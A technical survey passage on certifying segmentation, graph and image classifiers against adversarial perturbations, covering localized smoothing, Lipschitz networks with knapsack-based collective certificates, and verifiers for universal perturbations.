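In these comparisons, localized smoothing processed 15 times as many images as SegCertify. It needed 10,240 copies for each of the 15 cells, or 153,600 in total, while SegCertify used one batch of 10,240 for the whole image. With the same amount of computation, SegCertify could use 153,600 copies for the whole image.

Schuchardt and colleagues ran this comparison too, and SegCertify did better over most of the range of mean IoU. Localized smoothing kept its advantage only for models with a mean IoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. The setting that gained 6.1 points has a mean IoU of about 52.4%, at the bottom edge of the lower range.

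Extra copies help because they give a tighter lower bound on q. A unanimous vote of 153,600 copies gives a bound of about 99.99%, which raises the largest radius from 2.97 to 3.72 times the noise. SegCertify's radius for its most stable pixels thus grows by up to a quarter without any increase in noise.

The comparison with equal totals matters more for choosing a method, since sampling takes nearly all the time. The comparison with equal copies per pixel shows that the U-Net is local enough to benefit from noise that differs between regions. With equal totals, though, the benefit was usually too small to make up for dividing the samples among 15 batches.

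Localized smoothing did even worse on Cityscapes. Schuchardt and colleagues tested it on 50 street scenes, using a grid of 24 cells and DeepLabv3, a network designed to use a wide area around each pixel. With the same total number of images as the baseline, it gave stronger certificates only for models with a mean IoU below 0.11. With 24 times as many images, it gave stronger certificates only for models below 0.21. Models that poor have no practical use, given that the ordinary network in SegCertify's tests reached 0.76.

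They offer three possible explanations. To save computing time, they had trained these models on equal noise rather than on the localized noise used for certification. Distance in the grid may be a poor guide to which parts of the input DeepLabv3 uses, or the network may not be local enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Sampling 153,600 copies of a street scene took 1,204 seconds, so the version with 24 times as many copies would need about eight hours per image. Massena and colleagues left localized smoothing out of their 2025 speed comparison, citing the 1,204 seconds. They also describe its noise as isotropic, meaning equal in all directions, but this is true only of SegCertify's noise.

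### A certificate for yes-or-no data

For graph attributes, where the noise flips entries at random, localized smoothing needs a different flip probability for each region. The running time of earlier certificates grows exponentially with the number of different probabilities, so Schuchardt and colleagues developed the faster variance-constrained certificate.

The smoothed classifier averages the network's scores over the noisy copies, instead of counting votes, and returns the label with the highest average. Because the scores for all labels add up to 1, if a label's average stays above one half, no other label can have a higher one. For each prediction, the certificate uses the mean μ and variance ζ of the label's score.

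Let π(z) be the probability of drawing the noisy copy z from the clean input, and π′(z) the probability of drawing it from the attacked one. The quantity

ρ = Σ_z π′(z)² / π(z)

measures how far apart the two distributions are, and equals 1 if they are identical. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the attack can lower the average score by at most √(ζ(ρ − 1)). The prediction is therefore safe if μ is above one half and

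ρ < 1 + (μ − ½)² / ζ.

The theorem as printed in the paper lacks the square on (μ − ½), but the proof has it.

The noise flips each entry independently, so ρ is a product with one factor for every entry that the attacker changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. If the noise flips entry d with probability θ_d, then

w_d = ln( (1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d) ),

η = ln( 1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ ).

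Suppose a label has an average score of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, which gives a threshold of 2.83. An entry with a flip probability of 0.1 has a weight of 2.09, and one with a flip probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.15. The prediction is therefore robust to one changed entry where the noise is weak, or to 18 where it is strong.

For sparse graphs, the noise again adds and deletes attributes with separate probabilities, and the attacker's additions and deletions have separate weights. If the noise adds attributes with probability 0.01 and deletes them with probability 0.6, an addition by the attacker has a weight of 2.80 and a deletion has a weight of 0.49, so one addition counts almost as much as six deletions.

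### Results on citation graphs

For the graph experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues chose APPNP, a network that first classifies each node by its own attributes and then spreads these predictions through the graph. Distant nodes can influence a prediction, but close and well-connected ones have the most influence. They divided Citeseer into five clusters and counted the edges between them. When classifying the nodes in one cluster, they deleted few attributes in that cluster and more in the others, up to 95% in the clusters with the fewest links to it.

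Localized smoothing was compared with a baseline, the smoothing certificate by Bojchevski and colleagues, which used equal noise across the whole input. Each method used 500,000 noisy copies in total, but localized smoothing split them among clusters, leaving only 100,000 for each cluster's predictions. (The paper's notes on running time give a total of five million.) Localized smoothing still did better than the baseline. For deleted attributes, its average radius was up to three times as large. The most robust baseline model had an average radius of 5.67 deletions, which isn't comparable with the 351.73 in the 2021 paper because that figure came from the other formula and a strictly local network.

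The most accurate locally smoothed model was also about seven percentage points more accurate than any model with equal noise everywhere. This is surprising because localized smoothing adds more noise to distant clusters. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that the extra noise suppresses misleading details there, while nearby nodes keep their attributes.

Part of the larger radius comes from the new base certificate rather than localization. With equal noise, the variance-constrained certificate gave stronger guarantees against deletions than the older certificate. In one detailed comparison, even the naive count of the localized certificates beat the baseline for up to 15 deletions. The linear program added guarantees, mainly for five or more deletions. The difference in accuracy remained when both methods used the new certificate, so the new certificate doesn't explain it.

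Other tests gave mixed results. On Citeseer, a six-layer graph convolutional network, whose receptive fields cover most or all of the graph, had average radii for deletions that were at least 50% larger in some settings. On Cora-ML, APPNP also reached a 50% larger radius, but its accuracy was 8.6% lower. Another setting on Cora-ML increased the radius by 20% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The accuracy gain on Citeseer therefore doesn't seem to be a general feature of the method.

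Guarantees against added attributes were much weaker, and for the six-layer network and Cora-ML, some models with equal noise did better. This is because lowering the weight of an addition requires randomly deleting nearly all the attributes or adding perhaps 10% to 20% of all possible ones, which would destroy the sparsity of the data. For the six-layer network, the average radius of the new base certificates was at least 50% below the best value from the older certificate, and the linear program could not make up the difference.

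### Choosing where the noise should be strong

Someone has to decide in advance which parts of the input matter to which outputs. A wrong decision weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it, because the weights follow from the noise actually used and q comes from the network's actual answers. If the network relies on a region with strong noise, q, accuracy and the threshold all fall.

For citation graphs, the number of links between clusters was a good enough guide. For images, distance worked moderately well with one network and failed with another. The choice is likely to be harder for text, where the important words may be anywhere in the document.

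Hong and colleagues instead learn the pattern, using neural networks to set the noise level for each pixel. They report increases of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii on standard image classification datasets. They certify one label per image, but their guarantee for Gaussian noise has the same weighted form as the base certificates above, so the collective program could use a learned pattern for each group of outputs.

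If the noise pattern depends on the input, an attack may change the pattern. The shaped noise of Niazi and colleagues has the same weakness, and they cite earlier work showing that it can invalidate the guarantee. The 2022 experiments avoid this problem because the grid cells depend only on position and the graph clusters depend only on edges, which the attacker in those experiments could not change.

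*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may vary with the input as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed model sets the level and certifies that it stays constant, and the two certifications may use related noisy copies of the input. The method sets one level for the whole input. Extending it to localized smoothing would require certifying that the level in every region of the input stays constant.

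Even with a perfect noise pattern, each group of outputs would still need a separate batch of samples. *RRISE* (2026) says that sampling for each input still takes too much computation for applications that need quick answers. The remedies it surveys include taking fewer samples for easy inputs and reusing information from related classifiers. Lin and colleagues' analytic shortcut passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. They tested it on image classification, where each input has only one label.

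Schuchardt and colleagues proposed looking for base certificates that need no sampling. The collective program could use these without modification if they have the weighted form and are weak in different places for different outputs.

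## Segmentation networks with a bounded rate of change

Localized smoothing can beat the naive count, but it needs a separate batch of noisy copies for every region of the image. In a December 2025 paper that later appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by building segmentation networks whose scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate. One pass through such a network is enough for a collective certificate, which has no error probability and doesn't require the network to be local.

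### Lipschitz networks

Let F(x) be the vector of scores from which the network picks its labels. F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F. If L = 1, an input change of length 0.1 can move the scores by at most 0.1.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Computing this constant for a trained network is NP-hard, and the easy upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large to be useful. The solution is to build each layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so their constant is exactly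 1. One can keep a matrix orthogonal during training by computing it from unrestricted parameters, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.

Massena and colleagues rebuilt DeepLabV3 in this way, using layers from the software library *Orthogonium* (2025). Where the network joins the outputs of N branches, they divided the result by √N, because each branch may respond to the same input change at the maximum rate. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, with a version that only centres them. They ruled out transformers because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed modified attention layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

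The constraint makes the network less accurate. When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone on Cityscapes, the constrained network labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary one. Mean IoU fell more, from 64.6% to 51.8%. The constrained network's scores for competing labels were also too close together for useful certificates. For the certified networks, the researchers changed a temperature setting in the training loss to widen the gaps between scores, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

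With batches of 30 images, training took 2.36 times as long as for an ordinary network, but with batches of 100 it took only 1.09 times as long, because the extra work doesn't depend on batch size. *LipSSD* (2026) reports roughly doubled training time for an object detector with similar constraints, but doesn't yet provide certificates for the detector's output.

The certificates are only as reliable as the value of L they use. Brau and colleagues warn that one common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radii too large. They also describe flaws in the code of an earlier Lipschitz certifier for image classification. In one demonstration, that certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance where attacks succeeded.

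### One output change for all pixels

Take a single pixel first, and let m be its margin over the runner-up label. The shortest change that closes the gap lowers the first score by m/2 and raises the second by m/2, which has length m/√2. An attack of length ε moves the scores by at most Lε, so the pixel keeps its label for every ε below

r = m / (√2·L).

These radii alone would give nothing beyond the naive count, because they describe nested balls. But the Lipschitz bound also applies to the scores of all the pixels together. Let aₙ be the change in the scores of pixel n. The squared length of the whole change is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so

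Σₙ ‖aₙ‖² ≤ L²ε².

The pixels therefore compete for a limited amount of output change. Changing the label of pixel n uses at least L²rₙ² of it, so any group of pixels that change together must satisfy

Σ rₙ² ≤ ε², summed over the pixels in the group.

The largest such group is the solution of a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit:

maximize Σₙ tₙ

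subject to Σₙ rₙ²tₙ ≤ ε²,

with every tₙ either 0 or 1.

Sorting solves this knapsack problem exactly because every pixel has the same value, although knapsack problems are NP-hard in general. The procedure adds up the squared radii, starting from the smallest, until the next one would push the total above ε². This is optimal because the k smallest squared radii have the lowest total of any k pixels, so if their total exceeds ε², the total for any other k pixels does too. No linear relaxation is needed, so there is no integrality gap.

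Suppose an image has four pixels with radii 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the budget is 0.6 in ℓ2 distance. None of the pixels is certified when checked separately, because no radius is greater than 0.6. The table shows how much budget an attacker needs to change several labels together.

| Labels changed | Smallest total of squared radii | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
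| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The squared budget is 0.36, which covers two pixels but not three. At least two of the four labels therefore stay the same, though which two depends on the attack.

This count is the same as if each pixel depended on its own separate part of the input, like predictions P and Q in the earlier example, even though the network may use the whole image for every pixel. A single input change can still affect many pixels, but the bound on the whole vector prevents it from affecting all of them at the full rate.

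Randomized smoothing doesn't provide such a joint bound. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function, since Φ⁻¹(q) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. But this bound holds for each pixel separately. For N pixels together, it guarantees only a rate of √N/σ, which is too large for the knapsack to ever improve on the naive count.

### Two questions and several measures

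In the April 2026 slides *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena (2026) asks how far an attacker can lower pixel accuracy with noise of length 0.25, and how much noise the attacker needs to lower it by 30%.

The same sorted list gives both answers. In the example, a budget of 0.6 leaves at least two labels unchanged, and an attacker who wants to change three needs a budget of at least 0.71. For pixel accuracy, pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero, so they use none of the attacker's budget. When the network is in use and the correct labels are unknown, one can instead count how many of its predictions stay the same.

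The method also works for measures that concern only one class. To bound the share of a tumour that the network misses, for instance, one sorts only the tumour's pixels. IoU is harder to bound because an attacker can lower it either by making the network miss pixels of the class or by making it detect the class where it is absent. For each possible number of missed pixels, Massena and colleagues take the pixels with the smallest radii and use the rest of the budget on the false detections that require the least of it. The lowest IoU among these combinations is the bound.

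Computing this bound for people in the Cityscapes street scenes took 38 seconds for the whole test set. Without an attack, the IoU was 47.4%. The guaranteed value fell to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. At 0.1, the certificate still guarantees that more than 80% of all pixels are correct, but it guarantees almost nothing for the people in the picture.

### Comparison with smoothing on street scenes

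Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify, Fischer and colleagues' smoothing method, on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. SegCertify used an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained on noisy images. The certified pixel accuracy in the table is the share of pixels guaranteed to be correct, and pixels on which SegCertify abstains count as wrong.

| Radius | Method | Passes through the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
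|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The table understates how well smoothing does at a radius of 0.1, where the two methods look almost equal. A certificate for radius 0.17 is also valid at 0.1, so SegCertify with 120 copies guarantees at least 84.84% at both radii. The Lipschitz network is about 3 percentage points behind at 0.1 and 7.5 points behind at 0.17. The comparison is also slightly uneven because SegCertify was too slow to run on more than 100 images, while the Lipschitz figures cover the whole test set.

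Massena and colleagues describe their method as about 600 times faster than SegCertify, but much of that factor seems to come from how they ran SegCertify. Going from 60 to 120 copies added only three seconds to a run of about a minute, so the network itself can't account for most of the time. They mention that computing a p-value for each pixel also takes time. But a p-value depends only on the number of votes, which can take just 121 values with 120 copies, so looking the p-values up in a short table would remove nearly all of this time. Judging by the differences between the runs, the network passes themselves take roughly 4 to 14 seconds, which would make the Lipschitz network 40 to 140 times faster. It could still keep up with a slow video feed, which SegCertify couldn't.

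Another experiment computed both certificates for the same Lipschitz network, using photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. At a radius of 0.1, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat the knapsack bound. Smoothing therefore probably does better on Cityscapes largely because it can use a more accurate network, although with enough copies it also gives the tighter bound on the same network.

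Image classification shows a similar tradeoff. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 passes and 41.2% for the best Lipschitz network with one pass. The 41.2% figure comes from *LipNeXt* (2026), which scaled Lipschitz classifiers to billions of parameters and improved on earlier ones by 3 percentage points at this radius. Nobody seems to have built a Lipschitz segmentation network of that size.

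### Detecting polyps

Massena and colleagues used endoscopy to show where fast certificates might matter. A network could mark polyps on the video while the doctor works, and missing one could harm the patient. They trained a Lipschitz network on the Kvasir-SEG dataset and bounded its false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels it fails to mark. One pass takes about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for live use.

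The guarantees are weak. At a budget of 0.1, an attack might make the network miss up to 61.2% of the polyp pixels, averaged over the test images. This bound rises to 76.8% at 0.2 and 87.1% at 0.3. The guarantees are much stronger for some images. In one example, a smaller version of the network missed 1% of the polyp without an attack and would miss at most 14% at a budget of 0.25.

They also report that an attacker needs an average budget of at least 0.423 to reach a false negative rate of 70%, and 0.675 to reach 95%. These budgets are averaged over images, so a few very robust images can raise them well above the 0.2 that, by the first set of figures, might already be enough for 76.8%. For example, if nine images each require a budget of 0.1 and a tenth requires 3.3, the average is 0.42, but an attacker with 0.2 succeeds on nine of the ten. The figures for a fixed budget are the safer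 guide because a few very robust images have little effect on them.

### Impossible output changes

To see how loose the bounds are, Massena and colleagues ran three segmentation attacks on 500 of the pet photographs and kept the most damaging result for each image. At small budgets, accuracy under attack was close to the certified value, but the gap widened as the budget grew. Better attacks might close part of the gap. The rest comes from the certificate, which allows for every score change of length Lε or less, including changes that no input can produce.

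Most changes in the scores are probably of this kind. A Cityscapes image of this size has about 3.1 million colour values, while the network returns 19 scores for each of a million pixels, or about 20 million scores. An attacker controls only the colour values, so they can't set all the scores independently. The knapsack solution, however, moves the scores of each chosen pixel just far enough to change its label and leaves all other scores unchanged.

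As an extreme case, suppose every pixel copies a single score g(x), which has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals m at the given input, and changes its label when the score reaches zero. No attack shorter than m can change any label. But N copies of g together have a Lipschitz constant of √N, so the network has to divide each copy by √N to meet the joint bound. This reduces each pixel's certified radius to m/√N, which is m/1000 for a million pixels. At a budget of m/2, the knapsack then counts a quarter of the pixels as lost, although none of them can change.

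Neighbouring pixels on a road or a wall are likely to behave a little like these copies, and the Cityscapes results suggest tiny radii. Between budgets of 0.1 and 0.17, the certified accuracy falls by 4.46 percentage points, or about 47,000 pixels in an image of this size. Together, these pixels use up the extra 0.0189 of squared budget, so their typical radius is only about 0.0006 if we treat the average over the test set as one image. A pixel checked separately would need a radius more than 100 times as large to count at a budget of 0.1. The joint bound makes each pixel's own guarantee very weak, and the certificate is useful only because an attacker's budget has to cover tens of thousands of pixels at once.

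Massena and colleagues suggest using receptive fields to rule out some of the impossible changes, if the calculation stays fast enough for real-time use.

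## One perturbation added to many inputs

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change δ that an attacker adds to every input, hoping to make the classifier mislabel as many of them as possible. For example, a nearly transparent sticker on a camera lens alters every picture the same way. Such attacks are often more practical than ones tailored to each input, because the attacker doesn't need to know the inputs in advance.

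If we fix k inputs, their k labels depend only on δ. Together, these labels form the output of a multi-output classifier whose single input is δ, so the inequality S ≥ C ≥ N also applies. The naive count lets the attacker choose a different δ for each input. The budget usually limits the ℓ∞ norm, so no input value may change by more than ε.

Every prediction depends on the whole shared perturbation δ, so the attacker doesn't have to split the budget between receptive fields, as they would on a citation graph. A collective certificate can still guarantee more robust predictions than counting those certified individually, because different predictions may fail only under opposite changes, which a single δ can't make at once.

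Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) presented an early defence, without a certificate, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. They trained image classification and segmentation networks on attacked examples and found that this protects better against universal perturbations than against ones tailored to a single input. The universal perturbations that still fooled their networks were clearly visible.

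### Linear bounds on a margin

The certificates for this attack rely on linear bound propagation, which replaces each nonlinear step of a network with straight lines above and below it. Most of the networks use the ReLU function, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer leaves a linear function of δ that is never above the margin. Let mᵢⱼ be the score of the correct label for input i minus the score of rival label j. Then

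mᵢⱼ(δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ for every permitted δ.

Prediction i keeps its certificate at a given δ if this bound is positive for every rival label.

Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and one prediction has the margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(−δ). The upper linear bound on ReLU gives ReLU(−δ) ≤ (1 − δ)/2, so the margin is at least 0.5 + δ. The prediction fails only when δ is −0.75 or lower, but this lower bound reaches zero at −0.5. A second prediction with the mirrored margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(δ) has the lower bound 0.5 − δ.

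### Opposite directions

The table shows both bounds for several values of δ.

| δ | Bound for the first prediction | Bound for the second prediction | Certificates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Either prediction can lose its certificate, so the naive count is zero. But the two bounds always add up to 1, so at least one is positive whatever δ the attacker chooses.

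An ordinary verifier reduces each linear function to its worst value, b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Both predictions then have the same worst value, −0.5, and the same radius, 0.5. They would also have these values if both bounds were 0.5 + δ, but then δ = −1 would break both certificates at once. The gain comes entirely from the signs of the coefficients, which are lost when only the radius is kept.

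### The program for a batch of inputs

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, put the linear bounds for all the inputs into one MILP. In a slightly simpler but equivalent form, it is:

minimize k − Σᵢ tᵢ

subject to aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ M(1 − sᵢⱼ) for every input i and rival label j,

tᵢ ≤ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ for every input i,

−ε ≤ δ_d ≤ ε for every input value d,

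with every tᵢ and sᵢⱼ either 0 or 1.

M is a constant at least as large as any value the bounds can take. The variable sᵢⱼ can be 1 only if δ makes the bound for rival j zero or negative, and tᵢ can be 1 only if this happens for at least one rival. The same δ appears in every constraint, which links the predictions.

As in the earlier collective programs, the number of yes-or-no variables doesn't depend on the size of the network. For 100 inputs and ten labels, there are 1,000 such variables, few enough for Zeng and colleagues to solve the MILP itself rather than its linear relaxation.

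In 2023, they tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using 100 random inputs in each of three runs. The table gives the share of inputs certified as correctly labelled.

| Dataset | Network | Training | ε | Naive count | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Conv-small | ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST | Conv-4-layer | on attacked examples | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
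| MNIST | Conv-big | ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| MNIST | Conv-big | on attacked examples | 32/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-2B | on attacked examples | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-4B | on attacked examples | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The gain disappears on the larger networks because each layer adds some error to the linear bounds, and the errors build up. Once a bound is negative even at δ = 0, the program can count the prediction as lost without moving δ, so the directions no longer help.

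Certified training, which rewards a network for having tight bounds, greatly increases the share of inputs that can be certified. At ε = 16/255, Zeng and colleagues certified 0.33% of the inputs for an ordinary network and 95.66% for one trained with interval bound propagation, a simple form of certified training. Three attacks lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by at most 0.41 percentage points, so the certificate gives almost no information about that network's true robustness. The paper lists the dataset as CIFAR-10, but all the networks in this comparison label about 99% of clean images correctly, which suggests MNIST.

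### From a batch to all inputs

An attacker with a universal perturbation also cares about inputs outside the tested batch. Zeng and colleagues prove that the certified share of a random batch of n inputs, minus a margin t, is a lower bound on the share of all inputs that survive. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ξ, where t solves

(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

Subtracting t from the MILP's minimum gives a bound that is likely to hold even if the attacker chooses a δ that does little damage in the batch but a lot elsewhere. The worst perturbation for the whole population doesn't depend on which inputs are in the batch. Under that perturbation, the certified share of the batch is therefore an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes, and it is unlikely to exceed the population's share by more than t. The MILP's minimum is at most this average, so the minimum minus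 t is unlikely to exceed the population's share.

For ξ = 0.1, t is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 inputs and 3.5 with 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and slightly smaller margin, √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)). With 1,000 digits and ε = 6/255, Zeng and colleagues certified that at least 84.73% of all digits are still classified correctly under the perturbation. A larger batch shrinks t and also tends to raise the certified share, because a single δ has to cause errors on more inputs.

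The certificate also covers some backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network responds to a chosen pattern, called a trigger. The trigger is a universal perturbation. When Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger of size 5/255, the certified share fell sharply before ε reached that value. Many triggers change a few pixels completely, which requires ε = 255/255, and no useful certificate exists at that size.

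### Tracking differences between runs

Relational verification means verifying a property that involves several runs of the same network. Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each input separately, then link the runs only through δ. Banerjee, Xu and Singh's *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced RaVeN, which also tracks how the runs differ inside the network.

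For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the difference between x₁ + δ and x₂ + δ is x₁ − x₂, whatever δ is. The first linear layer turns this difference into another known difference. After a ReLU, the difference is no longer known exactly, but it lies between zero and its value before the ReLU. Suppose a unit's input is 0.1 larger for x₁ + δ than for x₂ + δ, and each could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Bounding the unit's two outputs separately shows only that they differ by at most 1, while tracking the difference shows that the first output is larger by between 0 and 0.1.

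In later layers, the differences are known only as ranges. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how RaVeN carries these ranges through a ReLU. If a difference Δ before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the difference after it is at least l(u − Δ)/(u − l) and at most u(Δ − l)/(u − l). Both bounds are again linear in Δ, so an optimization program can include them.

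RaVeN needs extra constraints for every layer and across all the runs. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, found that these constraints limit how many inputs RaVeN can handle, and compared their own verifier with it on only five inputs at a time.

### Refining the bounds together

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, ICML 2024) introduces RACoon, a verifier that avoids these constraints. The slope α of the lower line αz can differ for every ReLU and every input. Earlier verifiers choose the slopes to maximize each prediction's worst-case margin separately, whereas RACoon chooses them to prove that no single δ makes every prediction in a group wrong.

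A small example shows why the two goals conflict. Let δ again lie between −1 and 1. One prediction has the margin ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.2 and another has the margin 0.3 − δ.

- With α = 0, the bound for the first margin is −0.2 for every δ. This is the best worst case any slope can give, but it counts the prediction as lost everywhere, so δ = 0.5 appears to break both.
- With α = 1, the bound is δ + 0.3. Its worst value is −0.7, which is lower. But it is negative only for δ below −0.3, while the second margin is negative only for δ above 0.3, so no δ breaks both.

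To test a group, RACoon takes a weighted average of the linear bounds, with weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. If some δ made all the margins in the group negative, the average would be negative too. Its smallest value over all permitted δ is

Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁,

so if this is positive, at least one prediction in the group always survives. For the bounds 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, equal weights make the coefficients cancel, and the value is 0.5. Putting all the weight on one prediction gives −0.5, the result of checking it separately. RACoon adjusts the weights and slopes together by gradient ascent. Any values it reaches give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best possible.

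With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 groups, which is far too many to refine them all. RACoon first removes the inputs that it can certify separately, then refines small groups drawn from at most ten of the rest. It passes the resulting linear bounds to an MILP like that of Zeng and colleagues.

In the 2024 experiments, each test used 20 digits or 10 photographs. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.15, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the naive count and the earlier MILP both certified 69.0%, while RACoon certified 85.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 6/255, the naive count and the earlier MILP both certified 17%, and RACoon certified 39%. No test took more than 12 seconds on average.

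Banerjee and Singh also applied RACoon to strings of 20 binary digits, where each digit is a separate image and a faulty scanner might distort them all in the same way. For one network, separate certificates guaranteed at most 12 misread digits, the earlier MILP guaranteed at most 11, and RACoon guaranteed at most 3. The user cares about the number of errors here because an error-correcting code can repair a few wrong digits wherever they occur.

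The baselines in this comparison didn't adjust their slopes at all, so these gains combine the effect of adjusting the slopes with the effect of adjusting them jointly. When Suresh and colleagues later compared RACoon with α-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts the slopes for each input separately, RACoon was ahead by 0 to 7.8 percentage points. Much of the earlier improvement therefore probably came from adjusting the slopes at all, rather than from adjusting them jointly.

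### Branching

A verifier can remove the error at a ReLU by branching, which means treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases. The function is linear in each case, and the proof must succeed in every case. For the margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(−δ), splitting at δ = 0 moves the point of failure from −0.5 to its true position at −0.75. Each further split can double the number of cases, so verifiers branch only on the ReLUs that seem to matter most.

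RABBit, the verifier by Suresh and colleagues, combines branching with RACoon's joint refinement. For small groups of inputs, it branches on all the runs together and refines the bounds jointly in each case. When this proves that no δ breaks the whole group S, the MILP gains the constraint

Σ tᵢ ≤ |S| − 1, summed over the inputs in S.

Branching on several runs at once uses up cases quickly. A limit of 1,000 cases for three inputs allows about ten per input, since 10³ = 1,000, but branching on each input separately allows 333. RABBit therefore also branches on each input separately. It keeps the coefficients a that RACoon found and uses the extra cases only to raise the constant b, which tightens the bounds without adding more of them to the MILP.

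The 2024 comparison ran ten tests per network, with 50 inputs per test and a 50-minute limit. The table gives the certified share for five of the nine settings. The column for separate branching shows the best result from three verifiers that branch but treat each input as if it were attacked alone.

| Dataset and network | ε | α-CROWN (separate) | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | Separate branching | RABBit |
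|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, ordinary training | 1/255 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, robust training | 5/255 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig, robust training | 2/255 | 51.8% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, ordinary training | 0.07 | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, robust training | 0.15 | 38.0% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 60.2% | 63.4% |

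Branching on each input separately beat RACoon in all nine settings, even though it doesn't use the constraint that the attacker must apply the same δ to every input. RABBit's lead over the best separate method was between 0.6 and 4.8 percentage points, or at most two or three inputs out of 50. Accounting for the shared perturbation therefore helps much less once the individual proofs are strong, at least on these networks. RACoon is still a good option when only seconds are available.

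The percentages also exclude inputs that the network mislabels without an attack. The robustly trained ConvSmall network in the second row correctly classifies only 45.9% of clean photographs, and 59.8% of that group is about 27% of all photographs.

Training can also take the shared perturbation into account. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) introduced CITRUS, a certified training method for this attack. Suresh and colleagues certified 74.6% of digits at ε = 0.15 for a network trained with CITRUS, against 63.4% for one trained with SABR, a method for single inputs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the results were almost equal, at 83.6% for CITRUS and 84.0% for SABR.

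In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, which branches on the differences between runs. It considers two cases separately, one where a unit's input is larger in the first run and one where it is larger in the second. In a tiny example network, branching on a single run's value limited the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, while branching on a difference raised the lower limit to −0.067. Across 817 problems, SABRE solved more and took less time than branching on single runs.

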